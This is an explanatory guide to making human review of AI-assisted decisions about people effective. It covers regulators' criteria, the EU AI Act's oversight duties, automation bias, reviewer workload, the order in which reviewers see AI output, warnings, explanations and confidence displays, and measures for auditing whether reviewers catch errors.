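Written permission to override the AI achieves little if reviewers expect to be blamed for wrong overrides but not for accepting wrong results. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens advises organisations not to punish reviewers for mistakes but still to assess the quality of their work. An employer could do both by examining a sample of accepted results as closely as it examines overrides.

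A reviewer's authority also depends on who they report to. Suppose a junior recruiter reports to the manager who bought the tool and promised that it would halve hiring time. Every override takes time and makes the purchase look like a mistake, so the recruiter may rarely override the tool, even with permission to do so. If teams with similar cases have very different override rates, the employer should check who manages them. It is safer for reviewers to report to someone responsible for the quality of the decisions, such as a university's head of admissions. The employer can also promise not to penalise overrides, as the Platform Work Directive requires of platforms.

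For decisions with serious effects, such as disciplinary proceedings, the EDPS checklist calls for more than one person to review the case independently, with a documented way to settle disagreements. This at least doubles the time spent on review, and the extra review adds little if all the reviewers report to the tool's sponsor.

### Knowing the tool and seeing the file

A reviewer needs to understand both the decision and the system. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests asking whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. Reviewers should also know how often the algorithm makes mistakes, which groups it may flag more often and how its output changes when an input changes. Few people are experts in both medicine and machine learning, for example, so the regulator also suggests using a team in which some members judge the case and others judge the algorithm's output.

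Police officers and judges in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to assess the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the EDPS, many of them lacked the training to interpret its output, and some followed its recommendations uncritically. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens cites an Austrian administrative court ruling that an organisation must train and instruct its reviewers so that they do not adopt an algorithm's results uncritically.

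Training should focus on the tool itself, since a short general introduction to AI could increase over-reliance. The EDPS checklist recommends exercises built around the system's known failures. For example, a recruiter who has seen the tool mark down several good applicants for career breaks knows to check for the same error in later applications.

Some systems may be too opaque for reviewers to interpret, even with training. In a 2019 ICO blog post, *Automated Decision Making*, Binns and Gallo warned that a decision might count as solely automated if the reviewer could not interpret the system.

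The fifth criterion is clearly not met when the reviewer has a score but no file. Even the tool's own data may not be enough. The ICO's draft refers to the data and factors "on which the decision was based", while Binns and Gallo said that reviewers must also take additional factors into account. In a Dutch example, an algorithm flags a warehouse employee who clocked in later than colleagues. Rechecking the clock-in times would only confirm the flag, but the reviewer notices that the employee had a dentist's appointment that day.

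A reviewer should not always seek more information. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that asking for further details can itself distress the person, and that data protection law limits what a reviewer may collect. A recruiter, for example, should not search an applicant's social media for something the tool missed.

Reviewers also know some things that are hard to put into numbers. The regulator describes an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities, although an algorithm has given the candidate's cover letter a 9. The interviewer may defer to the score because it looks easier to defend. An employer that wants independent judgement has to accept a short reason for an override, such as "could not describe leading a team".

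### Late arrivals and factory pay

The ICO accepts the HR manager's check of lateness records, described earlier, as meaningful involvement, but the review could still be poor. If the manager only counts the late arrivals again, nobody will find out about the dentist's appointment.

The factory in the ICO's example sets pay for each shift by predicted productivity, with no human review. Appointing a supervisor would not be enough to fix this. If the factory had 200 workers, spending two minutes on each worker's rate would take six hours and 40 minutes per shift, and the supervisor would still need something to compare the prediction with, such as output records or reports of broken machines. Setting rates once a quarter would help these workers more than having a supervisor sign off on every shift's rates, because the supervisor could then spend 15 minutes on each worker, for a total of 50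 hours a quarter.

### Targets and motives

A reviewer can have the power, training and information to catch mistakes and still not try. A 2024 study by Sterz and colleagues, which the EDPS builds on, sets out four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a way to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", meaning a commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. The ICO's criteria overlap with the first three conditions but have no equivalent of the fourth.

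Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, failed on the fourth condition. The system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. The EDPS says they had, in theory, the power and understanding to override the system, but many processed notices without proper review, partly because performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

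Choosing more conscientious staff may not solve this. The EDPS also describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on hiring and lending decisions, with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. An employer should therefore look at its targets first, since a daily quota penalizes reviewers for disagreeing with the system if an override takes longer than an approval.

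In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge raised a more basic objection, that organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine's work. She called this checking "an impossible task". Reviewing decisions about people is often more manageable, because the reviewer can have information that the system lacks. But when a reviewer has only the system's data and uses it less well, Bainbridge's objection is hard to answer. Training and authority could then produce a confident reviewer who makes the results worse, as most of the bail judges did.

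Good reviewers cannot make up for a bad system. If a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, the EDPS checklist advises the organisation to deal with the risks before putting the system into use.

### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The EU AI Act divides responsibility for oversight between two organisations. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. It can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

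- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system.

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties, which start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The deployer can still decide how to organise its own staff, and the Act sets no limit on how many cases a reviewer may handle.

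Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests that support for reviewers could include a confidential adviser and colleagues they can ask for help. The ICO does not mention support in its criteria.

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, observes that teams point to an organisational chart and assume that this satisfies Article 26. A chart shows who the reviewer is and who they report to, but an inspector would also want evidence that the reviewer has training, access to files and enough time.

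### Who has to deal with automation bias

Article 14 mentions automation bias, but Article 26 does not. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of the bias. The bias occurs in the deployer's organisation, and its causes include workload, tiredness, training and the social environment. A provider controls the interface, including any on-screen warnings, and the instructions, but it cannot stop an employer from giving one recruiter 400 files a day.

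Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to tell people that automation bias exists. They also point out that awareness is only one way to reduce the bias. Giving reviewers fewer cases could prevent mistakes without making them more aware of it.

The wording may also encourage providers to design systems that make reviewers too suspicious, because a provider could reduce its legal risk by casting doubt on every output. The unnecessary overrides would then burden the deployer and replace correct decisions about some people with wrong ones.

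Enforcement is also difficult because a single wrong decision rarely shows that automation bias caused it, and often nobody can say for certain what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider treats the results as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of another's. If the employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test. But inviting one more woman would make the rates equal, and the employer might reasonably think the process was fair. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including time stamps that show how quickly reviewers decided.

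The Act's drafting can reasonably be defended. It follows EU product safety law in concentrating on the provider, who is in the best position to change a confusing interface before hundreds of employers buy it. The Act also covers very different uses, so a fixed list of remedies that suits a hospital could make no sense in a school. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that the weak wording may reflect uncertainty about what causes and reduces automation bias. They also suggest that naming only this bias could be a deliberate choice to tolerate human mistakes more readily than a shift of power to machines.

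The gap may also be smaller than it looks. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles can plausibly be read together, so that the "necessary" training under Article 26 includes training about automation bias. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research, and ideally to bind deployers as well as providers. They say that testing every review process for the bias might be the "gold standard", but doubt that legislators will require anything so expensive.

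An employer does not need to wait for this to be settled. The provider can explain in its instructions how the tool tends to fail, but only the employer can decide how many files a recruiter reads in a day.

### How long each case gets

Suppose a recruiter has one eight-hour day to review 400 applications. That allows 72 seconds for each application, or 63 if breaks and messages take an hour. In that time the recruiter has to open the file, read it, compare it with the score and decide.

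The average also doesn't show that disagreeing with the tool takes longer than agreeing. Suppose the recruiter needs one minute to accept a result and ten to override it, because overriding requires reading the whole file and writing down a reason. Accepting all 400 results would take 400 of the day's 480 minutes. Each override adds nine minutes, so even without breaks the recruiter has time for only eight, or 2% of the applications. If the tool is wrong in 20 cases, at least 12 mistakes will remain, even if the recruiter notices every one. The employer may then take the low override rate as evidence that the tool is accurate.

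Organisations' own descriptions of their oversight do not show whether reviewers have enough time. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey of organisations using AI in which 84% said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and 2% reported no oversight. But a recruiter with 72 seconds per file would also count as checking outputs, and the ICO's recruitment study found that many employers had misjudged how automated their decisions were.

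No single number of minutes is right. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving than to judge whether it shows a driving offence. An employer can find out what its own cases need by timing several reviewers on a sample of files, with no quota, before it introduces the tool. The staffing then follows:

reviewer-days needed = (number of cases × minutes per case) / (minutes available per reviewer per day)

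If a proper review takes six minutes and a reviewer works seven hours a day, 400 applications take 2,400 minutes, or about 5.7 reviewer-days. Timed reviews should include cases that end in an override, or the average will be too low. The EDPS checklist also recommends a maximum workload for each shift (70 applications in this example), no other duties during review, and "cool-down" periods for people who make high-stakes or emotionally demanding decisions.

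### More staff, fewer cases or an automated decision

An employer that has given one recruiter a day for work that takes nearly six has three honest options.

The first is to pay for the time. Six recruiters could finish in a day, or one could finish in six days if the applicants can wait. This is the best choice when a mistake is serious and the reviewer has useful information that the tool lacks, as when deciding whether to dismiss an employee.

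The second is to review fewer cases. The employer could first screen applicants with a fixed rule, such as requiring a driving licence for a driving job. It could also make some decisions less often, like the factory that sets pay quarterly. Letting the tool select which files the recruiter opens does not help, because the rejections the recruiter never reads are still automated decisions.

The third is to admit that some or all of the decisions are automated and apply the safeguards. In the UK, the employer could have a recruiter review 70 applications properly and let the system decide the other 330, as long as the employer meets the restrictions on special category data and gives those 330 applicants the safeguards in Article 22C. If 17 of them asked for a human review and each took 15 minutes, that would add just over four hours of work.

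In the EU, this option also needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. Without one, the employer has to pay for the reviewers or stop using the tool to reject people.

Keeping one recruiter at 72 seconds a file is worse for applicants than admitting that the decision is automated. Admitting it disadvantages them because the tool's mistakes will stand unless someone objects. But with one recruiter working at that speed, they get hardly any review, and nobody offers them the safeguards for automated decisions because the employer records that a person reviewed their files.

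## Choosing when and how the reviewer sees the AI's output

Seeing the AI's output too soon can worsen a reviewer's judgement, even when the reviewer has enough authority, information and time. Software often shows the output as soon as the reviewer opens the file, but an organisation can choose a different order of work. The table compares five ways to order the work.

| Order of work | Benefit | Cost in time | Error it leaves |
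|---|---|---|---|
| **AI first:** the reviewer sees the output, reads the file and decides | The output can point to something the reviewer would miss | Often less than working alone | Wrong output that colours how the reviewer reads the file |
| **Human first:** the reviewer reads the file, records a judgement, sees the output and then decides | The reviewer has a view of their own to compare with the output | A full unaided review, plus the comparison | Right advice that the reviewer rejects to defend the first judgement |
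| **AI as a query:** the reviewer finishes the decision, and the system asks for a second look if its own result is very different | The output cannot affect most decisions | A full unaided review, plus some second looks | Mistakes that the reviewer and the system share |
| **Output withheld:** the reviewer works alone in chosen cases | Wrong output cannot mislead the reviewer in those cases | A full unaided review of those cases | Mistakes that the output would have corrected |
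| **Cases divided:** the system decides some cases and the reviewer decides the rest | The reviewer can concentrate on the cases where a human adds most | The least overall | The system's mistakes in cases that nobody reviews |

Dividing the cases between the reviewer and the system is the only one of these options that leaves some people without a human review. If the decisions are significant, those the system makes alone fall under the rules on solely automated decisions.

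### An essay that the AI has marked too low

Suppose a pupil's essay deserves 65 out of 100. The pupil sets out the evidence first and states the argument on the last page. An AI system gives the essay 50 and comments that it "lacks a clear argument". Without seeing the AI's output, the pupil's teacher would take nine minutes and give it 64.

When the AI's output comes first, the teacher opens the essay and sees the 50 and the comment. She looks for an argument in the introduction, doesn't find one, and reads the rest quickly. The mark still seems harsh, so she raises it to 57. This takes seven minutes and leaves the pupil eight marks short, although the teacher believes she has corrected the AI. The Greek teachers described earlier also removed only part of the error in a harsh mark. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, a theoretical paper, suggests this happens because output that arrives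 before people have formed a view favours one interpretation, so they consider fewer alternatives.

**Human first.** The teacher reads the essay and records a 64, with the note "argument comes late but is well supported". The system then shows its mark and comment. She checks the last page, sees that the comment is wrong and keeps her mark. This takes 11 minutes. The note helps because it gives her something specific to compare with the AI's comment. But if she had been tired, missed the last page and recorded a 52, the AI's 50 would have reassured her.

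**AI as a query.** The teacher submits her mark of 64. Because it differs from the AI's 50 by more than ten marks, the system asks her to look again. She rereads the essay for four minutes and confirms her mark. The query should not reveal the AI's mark or say that hers looks generous, because either could pull her mark down. The method's weakness is that a teacher who gave the essay 55 would get no query, since 55 is only five marks from the AI's 50.

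For a class of 30, these times add up to three and a half hours with the AI first and five and a half hours with the teacher first. Using the AI to query the teacher's marks takes just under five hours if it queries six essays. Lowering the limit to five marks would catch more mistakes but also send the teacher back to more essays that she marked correctly.

However, if the teacher had misread the mark scheme and the AI had applied it correctly, seeing the AI's mark first might have prevented her mistake.

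### Does judging first help?

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, randomly assigned 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university to three groups of 80. One group judged each classroom scenario before seeing an AI recommendation, another saw the recommendation first, and a third worked without AI. Participants chose a teaching plan and the reason for it. In one scenario, a pupil rarely spoke in class but took notes and finished the work. The wrong recommendation was to call on pupils at random, on the assumption that the pupil's silence showed a lack of engagement.

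Each AI group received six right and six wrong recommendations, as judged by a panel of experts. Both groups answered twice, so a second look at the scenario cannot explain the difference between them.

When the recommendation was wrong, those who judged before seeing it had 1.9 times the odds of choosing both the right plan and the right reason (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2.6). For example, if 40% of answers were right with the AI first, about 56% would be right with the human first. Those who judged first were also much less likely to copy both parts of a wrong recommendation.

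When the AI's recommendation was right, people who judged before seeing it did slightly worse. Their odds of answering correctly were 0.82 times those of people who saw it first. The confidence interval ran from 0.60 to 1.13, so the order may have made no difference in these cases, but a real loss is also possible. If 70% of answers were right with the AI first, this ratio would mean about 66% were right with the human first.

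That possible loss matters because real tools are usually right more often than the AI in this experiment. In the two examples, judging first gains 16 percentage points when the AI is wrong and loses about four when it is right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong in more than about one case in five. The starting percentages are invented and the loss is uncertain, so a school should not adopt this as a threshold. But the calculation shows why the best order depends on how often the tool is wrong as well as how easily it misleads people. The best order also depends on which mistakes matter more. A school might accept a few more ordinary marking errors to avoid repeating the AI's mistake for every pupil who writes in an unusual style.

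Wrong advice can still sway people who judge a case first. The pathologists and cadets described earlier all made a judgement before seeing the AI's, and some of them still abandoned correct answers.

### Forced reflection

Asking for a judgement first is one form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting people to make them think before they accept an output. Another form makes them wait before they see the AI's explanation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) compared three forcing designs with two simple kinds of explanation and with no AI, in an experiment with 199 people. People relied less on wrong advice with the forcing designs than with the explanations.

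The designs also had drawbacks. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) points out that they made people less likely to follow correct advice as well as incorrect advice. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work, and an organisation cannot assume that all its reviewers do.

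Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested 373 participants on decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who did not enjoy demanding mental work. Yan's result is more encouraging, but it comes from one university.

A forced pause gives people time to think, but they may not use it. A teacher who has to wait 30 seconds for the AI's mark may read the essay or may just wait. Asking her to record her own mark and a reason first makes her do some work, although she can still make up a mark without reading properly if she has too many essays.

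### Warnings about AI error

Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong is easier than changing the order in which they work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested warnings in three experiments, using a task that people could do well alone. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether each patient had an invented disease. The AI advised them on 60 images and was wrong on ten, all with the same mixture of colours, though the correct answer was visible in the image.

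In Experiment 1, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third received no accuracy figure. Experiments 2 and 3 used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people answered incorrectly on the ten images where the AI's advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
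| 1: 175 students | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 2: 198 people online | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 3: 243 people online | 32% | 35% | 4% |

In Experiment 1, participants who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct made errors 20% of the time. Saying that 20% were wrong gives the same information, but only the group told this did significantly better than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted task.

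Experiment 3 repeated the general warning from Experiment 2, but this time it made no significant difference while the AI was on. Warned participants still made about eight times as many errors as participants without the AI. People in both AI groups followed the AI even though most said they had noticed mistakes, and their average estimates of its error rate, about 20%, were close to the true 17%.

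Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and asked everyone to continue alone. In Experiment 3, the error rate on the same kind of image was then 15% for people who had received the warning, 24% for those who had used the AI without the warning, and 6% for those who had never used the AI. The researchers conclude that the warning made people less likely to keep repeating the AI's mistakes, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not statistically significant.

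Like training, a warning may work better if it covers the tool's own known mistakes. A teacher who reads "This tool often marks an essay down when the argument comes at the end" would know to check the last page, which she couldn't learn from "AI can make mistakes." None of these experiments tested a warning that identified the type of case the AI got wrong.

### Why an explanation can make wrong advice more convincing

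An explanation can make the system look competent, whether or not the recommendation is right. It can also make people feel that the system has already done the reasoning and shares responsibility for the result. An explanation may therefore fail to expose a bad recommendation, though people often expect it to.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked for these effects in an online experiment with 200 people. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. About half also saw how the car's features had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

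Over the 12 decisions, participants gave up a right answer for a wrong one about once on average and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times. Having an explanation was weakly associated with giving up right answers (a correlation of about 0.1), but in a group this size the association could be due to chance. So the experiment did not show that explanations made decisions worse overall.

Matschak and colleagues found that explanations made the AI's reasoning seem clearer to people. People who found it clearer tended to trust the AI's competence more and to hold it more responsible for the result, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers. But among people with similar trust and views on responsibility, those who found the reasoning clearer gave up fewer right answers. An explanation could therefore help people who examine it but harm those who take it as a sign of quality.

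These associations do not prove cause. Participants answered the questions about trust and responsibility after the task, so some who had followed the AI may have been justifying what they had done.

### When an explanation helps

Explanations are most useful when they make checking an answer easier than working it out. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* treats reliance as a choice in which people skip the check if it takes too much effort for what they expect to gain. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 people only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. *AI Watchdog* also describes research in which showing part of the AI's solution reduced reliance on wrong answers, but showing the complete solution worked better. This result also fits the effort-based explanation if a complete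 solution is easier to check.

An explanation such as "structure: −8, vocabulary: −4" is almost useless to the teacher, because she would have to mark the essay herself to find out whether the deductions were fair. She can check an explanation such as "The date in paragraph 3 is wrong" in a few seconds.

The comment that the essay lacks a clear argument is harder to check, because the teacher has to read the whole essay to confirm that something is missing. The explanation saves her no work, and she may rely on it instead of reading the essay. A recruiter has the same problem with "no evidence of leadership". An organisation could ask its provider to make the system list the passages it considered for each criterion, but the list may omit the passage that matters.

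The wording of the output also matters. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which people agreed with an AI more often when its output was an instruction than when it was only information. Reviewers may therefore be more likely to use their own judgement if a recruitment tool displays "two years' sales experience, no driving licence" than if it displays "reject".

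### Explaining an AI's bias

An explanation can also describe the system rather than the individual case. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people in the United States to decide whether to grant parole. Each person made decisions without AI, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed racial bias. The researchers invented the recommendations and the charts, and made the recommendations right half the time.

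The charts made almost no difference to overall accuracy, which was about 60% in all three conditions. People agreed with the AI in 57% of cases with the charts and 59% without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They found the version with charts harder to use. But when they refused parole, they were right 63% of the time with the charts, compared with 53% with recommendations alone and 45% without AI.

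The main finding was that people treated racial groups more equally with AI. The average gap between a person's accuracy for Black and white candidates was 27 percentage points without AI, 17 with recommendations and 11 with the charts. The accuracy gap between male and female candidates also shrank.

But participants made only eight decisions without AI, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who was right 60% of the time regardless of race would, on average, show gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points with these numbers, very close to the reported gaps. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation before the study and concluded that the unequal numbers would not have a significant effect. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers could account for most of the improvement, so the result needs repeating with equal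 numbers of decisions.

### Displays of confidence

Some systems show a confidence level for each result. This can help reviewers decide where to spend their time, but only if the confidence levels are *calibrated*. For example, about 70% of the predictions given a 70% chance should turn out to be correct.

The medical review found only two studies of such displays. In one, showing clinicians the AI's certainty generally improved their diagnoses, but they did worse when the certainty shown was high. In the other, explanations helped experts when the AI's certainty was low, but did not help non-experts. Explanations of uncertain results may therefore help only reviewers who could have made the decision without the AI.

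*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, August 2026 version) reports an online experiment in which US adults judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They usually saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was certain than when it was 50%. This is sensible if the AI is well calibrated, but it means the AI's most confident mistakes get the least checking.

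A simple display worked as well as a detailed one. People were right 72.5% of the time when they saw one of only three possible estimates, and 72.3% when they saw the exact estimate. This partly supports using red, yellow and green labels, although the experiment used numbers rather than colours. The participants also had to judge every statement, unlike the hiring manager described earlier, who barely looked at the "red" candidates.

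An organisation that uses a language model should also ask where the confidence figure comes from. On a sample of 5,000 statements, the probabilities that GPT-4o assigned internally to the words "true" and "false" gave the right answer 73% of the time. The confidence it stated when asked gave the right answer 68% of the time, hardly better than the 66% achieved by calling every statement true.

### Showing, withholding or automating

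Agarwal and colleagues ran the experiment to test a method for deciding which cases a person should see and whether to show them the AI's estimate. It works as follows:

1. Calibrate the AI's estimates against cases whose right answers are known.
2. Show people the estimates and record how often they are right at each level.
3. Compare this with how often the AI would be right alone.
4. Automate the cases in which the AI does better alone, and give people the rest.
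5. For the cases that people decide, work out whether seeing the exact estimate helps them.

If *x* is the AI's estimate that a statement is true, the AI alone is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V*(*x*) is the share of statements that people get right when they see that estimate. On accuracy alone, the rule is to automate when:

larger of *x* and 1 − *x* > *V*(*x*)

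In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The researchers' estimates at three levels show how the comparison works:

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the estimate are right |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when its estimate was between about 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. The best policy was therefore to automate the clear cases and give people the uncertain ones.

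The last step depends on whether people do better with the separate estimates or with only their average. Suppose half the statements in a group have estimates of 30% and half have 70%. If people are right 68% of the time when they see these figures, and 62% when they know only that the average is 50%, the system should show the figures. If seeing the figures made people so careless that they were right only 60% of the time, the system should withhold them. Agarwal and colleagues found that showing the estimates was better in their experiment, because people gained more accuracy from the information than they lost by making less effort.

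In the second stage, 2,000 other people tried five arrangements. The table also includes the AI working alone. The times are averages over all statements, including those that nobody had to read.

| Arrangement | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---:|---:|
| People decide without the AI's estimate | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide with the exact estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
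| People decide with one of three estimates | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides clear cases; people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

Withholding the estimate from everyone reduced accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points. Withholding it only in the uncertain cases barely reduced accuracy, because an estimate close to 50% contains little information. An organisation worried about automation bias could therefore hide the output in those cases.

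Participants in this experiment followed the AI too little, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Forced reflection or a warning might have made their results worse, because they already gave their own judgement too much weight. An organisation should find out whether its reviewers follow the AI too much or too little before it chooses a remedy.

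Human review adds less when the AI is better. Agarwal and colleagues used the same estimates of human behaviour to calculate how accurate decisions would be with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, with internet access. Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. Giving people the 14% of statements on which they would do better would raise this only to 86.7%. If people made every decision and saw Sol's estimate, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

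### Using the method for decisions about people

This result does not mean that a school or employer should automate its clear cases. The participants were checking facts they could look up, whereas a teacher or manager may know something about a person that is not in any system. The method could capture the value of that knowledge only by measuring the reviewers who have it.

The calculation also requires knowing the right answers. An employer doesn't have them for the applicants it rejected, but a school can get them for essays by having experienced teachers mark a sample independently and then agree on a fair mark. For a rough comparison, the school could divide a few hundred essays into three groups by the AI's confidence, without needing 1,501 participants. This could show whether the AI's suggested marks help or harm in each group, if the differences were fairly large.

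The basic rule counts all errors equally, but an organisation can choose another goal, such as giving more weight to unfairly low marks. The organisation also has to add the legal limits itself. A school that isn't allowed to let the AI set final grades can still use the comparison to decide when teachers should see the AI's mark. Dividing the work between teachers and the AI is much easier to justify for quizzes where a wrong mark has little effect.

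### Which remedies professionals have tried

Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2023 study of radiologists in which hiding the AI's prediction improved accuracy in some cases. Unlike the fact-checkers, the radiologists judged their own information fairly well but gave too little weight to the AI's. A remedy that works for members of the public may therefore do little for experienced staff.

The evidence for judging first comes closest to the work of schools, but Yan's participants were trainees choosing from fixed options, and no real pupil was involved. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 US doctors proposed treatment plans for a simulated patient before and after receiving AI support. The trial randomly varied the patient's race and sex but not the order of work, so it cannot show whether judging first is better.

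Clinicians have also tested explanations and displays of confidence, though for many design choices the medical review found only one or two studies each. The warnings in the tissue experiments, the charts of AI bias and the MIT method for dividing cases have been tried only on students or people recruited online.

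## Testing whether the review catches errors

A school or an employer cannot learn from experiments on students and online volunteers whether its own reviewers catch mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to find out. An auditor can use a checklist, asking for instance whether reviewers have had training and have a stop button. Or the auditor can test reviewers for a set period and count the wrong outputs they notice and correct.

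A checklist takes few resources, but an organisation can satisfy every item even if its reviewers approve every AI recommendation. A test directly measures whether reviewers catch errors, but it needs people who can design experiments, and its result may not hold in another office. Langer and colleagues suggest adding a test where a checklist gives no clear result. For serious decisions such as dismissals, a checklist is not enough, because none of its items shows whether anyone noticed a mistake.

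*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but do not work. To detect them, it recommends examining the quality of overrides, how often reviewers pass cases to someone more senior, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could actually change outcomes.

### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | Main weakness |
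|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Outputs accepted / outputs reviewed | A careful reviewer and a careless one can have the same rate |
| Share of wrong outputs caught | Wrong outputs overturned / wrong outputs reviewed | Someone who overturns everything scores 100% |
| Share of right outputs overturned | Right outputs overturned / right outputs reviewed | Someone who accepts everything scores a perfect 0% |
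| Time per case | Median time between opening a file and deciding | The reviewer may open a file without reading it |
| Differences between reviewers | The other measures for each reviewer, on similar cases | Reviewers who agree may share a mistake |
| Differences between groups | The other measures for each group of people reviewed | Small groups can differ a lot by chance |

An organisation needs both the second and third measures, because a reviewer can easily improve one by making the other worse. Both measures require someone to know the right answers.

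### Two reviewers with the same agreement rate

The school authority's tool flagged 170 pupils, 80 rightly and 90 wrongly. Suppose two reviewers each overturn 34 of the 170 flags. Reviewer A reads the files, and 27 of the flags she overturns are wrong. Reviewer B picks 34 flags at random, and about 18 of them are wrong, because 90 of the 170 flags are.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---:|---:|
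| Agreement with the tool | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong flags caught, out of 90 | 27 (30%) | 18 (20%) |
| Right flags overturned, out of 80 | 7 (9%) | 16 (20%) |
| False flags left | 63 | 72 |
| Missed cases left | 27 | 36 |
| Total errors left | 90 | 108 |

Without any review, the tool would leave 110 errors, so B's work achieves almost nothing. B overturns right and wrong flags equally often, as anyone would who could not tell them apart. A simple way to measure whether a reviewer can tell them apart is:

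share of wrong outputs caught − share of right outputs overturned

This gives 21 percentage points for A and zero for B. Someone who accepts every flag or rejects every flag also scores zero. The share of overrides that turn out to be right is less useful, because it can look good even for a reviewer who scores zero. For B it is 53%, the same as the share of all flags that were wrong.

A's review removes 27 false flags, but seven struggling pupils lose their help. Her review therefore does good overall only if missing a struggling pupil is less than about four times as bad as offering help to a pupil who doesn't need it (27/7 ≈ 3.9). An authority should decide how much worse it considers the first error before it calls her review a success.

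Neither reviewer can help the 20 pupils the tool missed. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The authority still has to sample unflagged files to find out about these pupils. One sample with no missed pupils doesn't prove that the tool misses nobody, because about one in eight random samples of 83 files would contain none of the 20.

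### What the logs can show

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on reviewing software, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing. This holds only if the reviewer has seen enough cases. If a tool is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who sees 50 outputs has a 60% chance of seeing no errors. Over 300 outputs, the chance falls to about 5%.

A high agreement rate is not a legal fault by itself. In 2019 the ICO wanted monitoring reports to flag reviewers who routinely agreed with a system and could not show that they had genuinely assessed its output, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report. A reviewer can therefore defend a 99% agreement rate with good records of those assessments.

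Auditors can use time logs to identify a bad review more reliably than to confirm a good one. If a reviewer rejected an applicant without opening the file, the auditor needs no further test. But a reviewer who knows about the log can leave a file open without reading it. The median review time can also mislead, because a reviewer who spends six minutes on each of 60 files and ten seconds on each of the other 40 has a median of six minutes.

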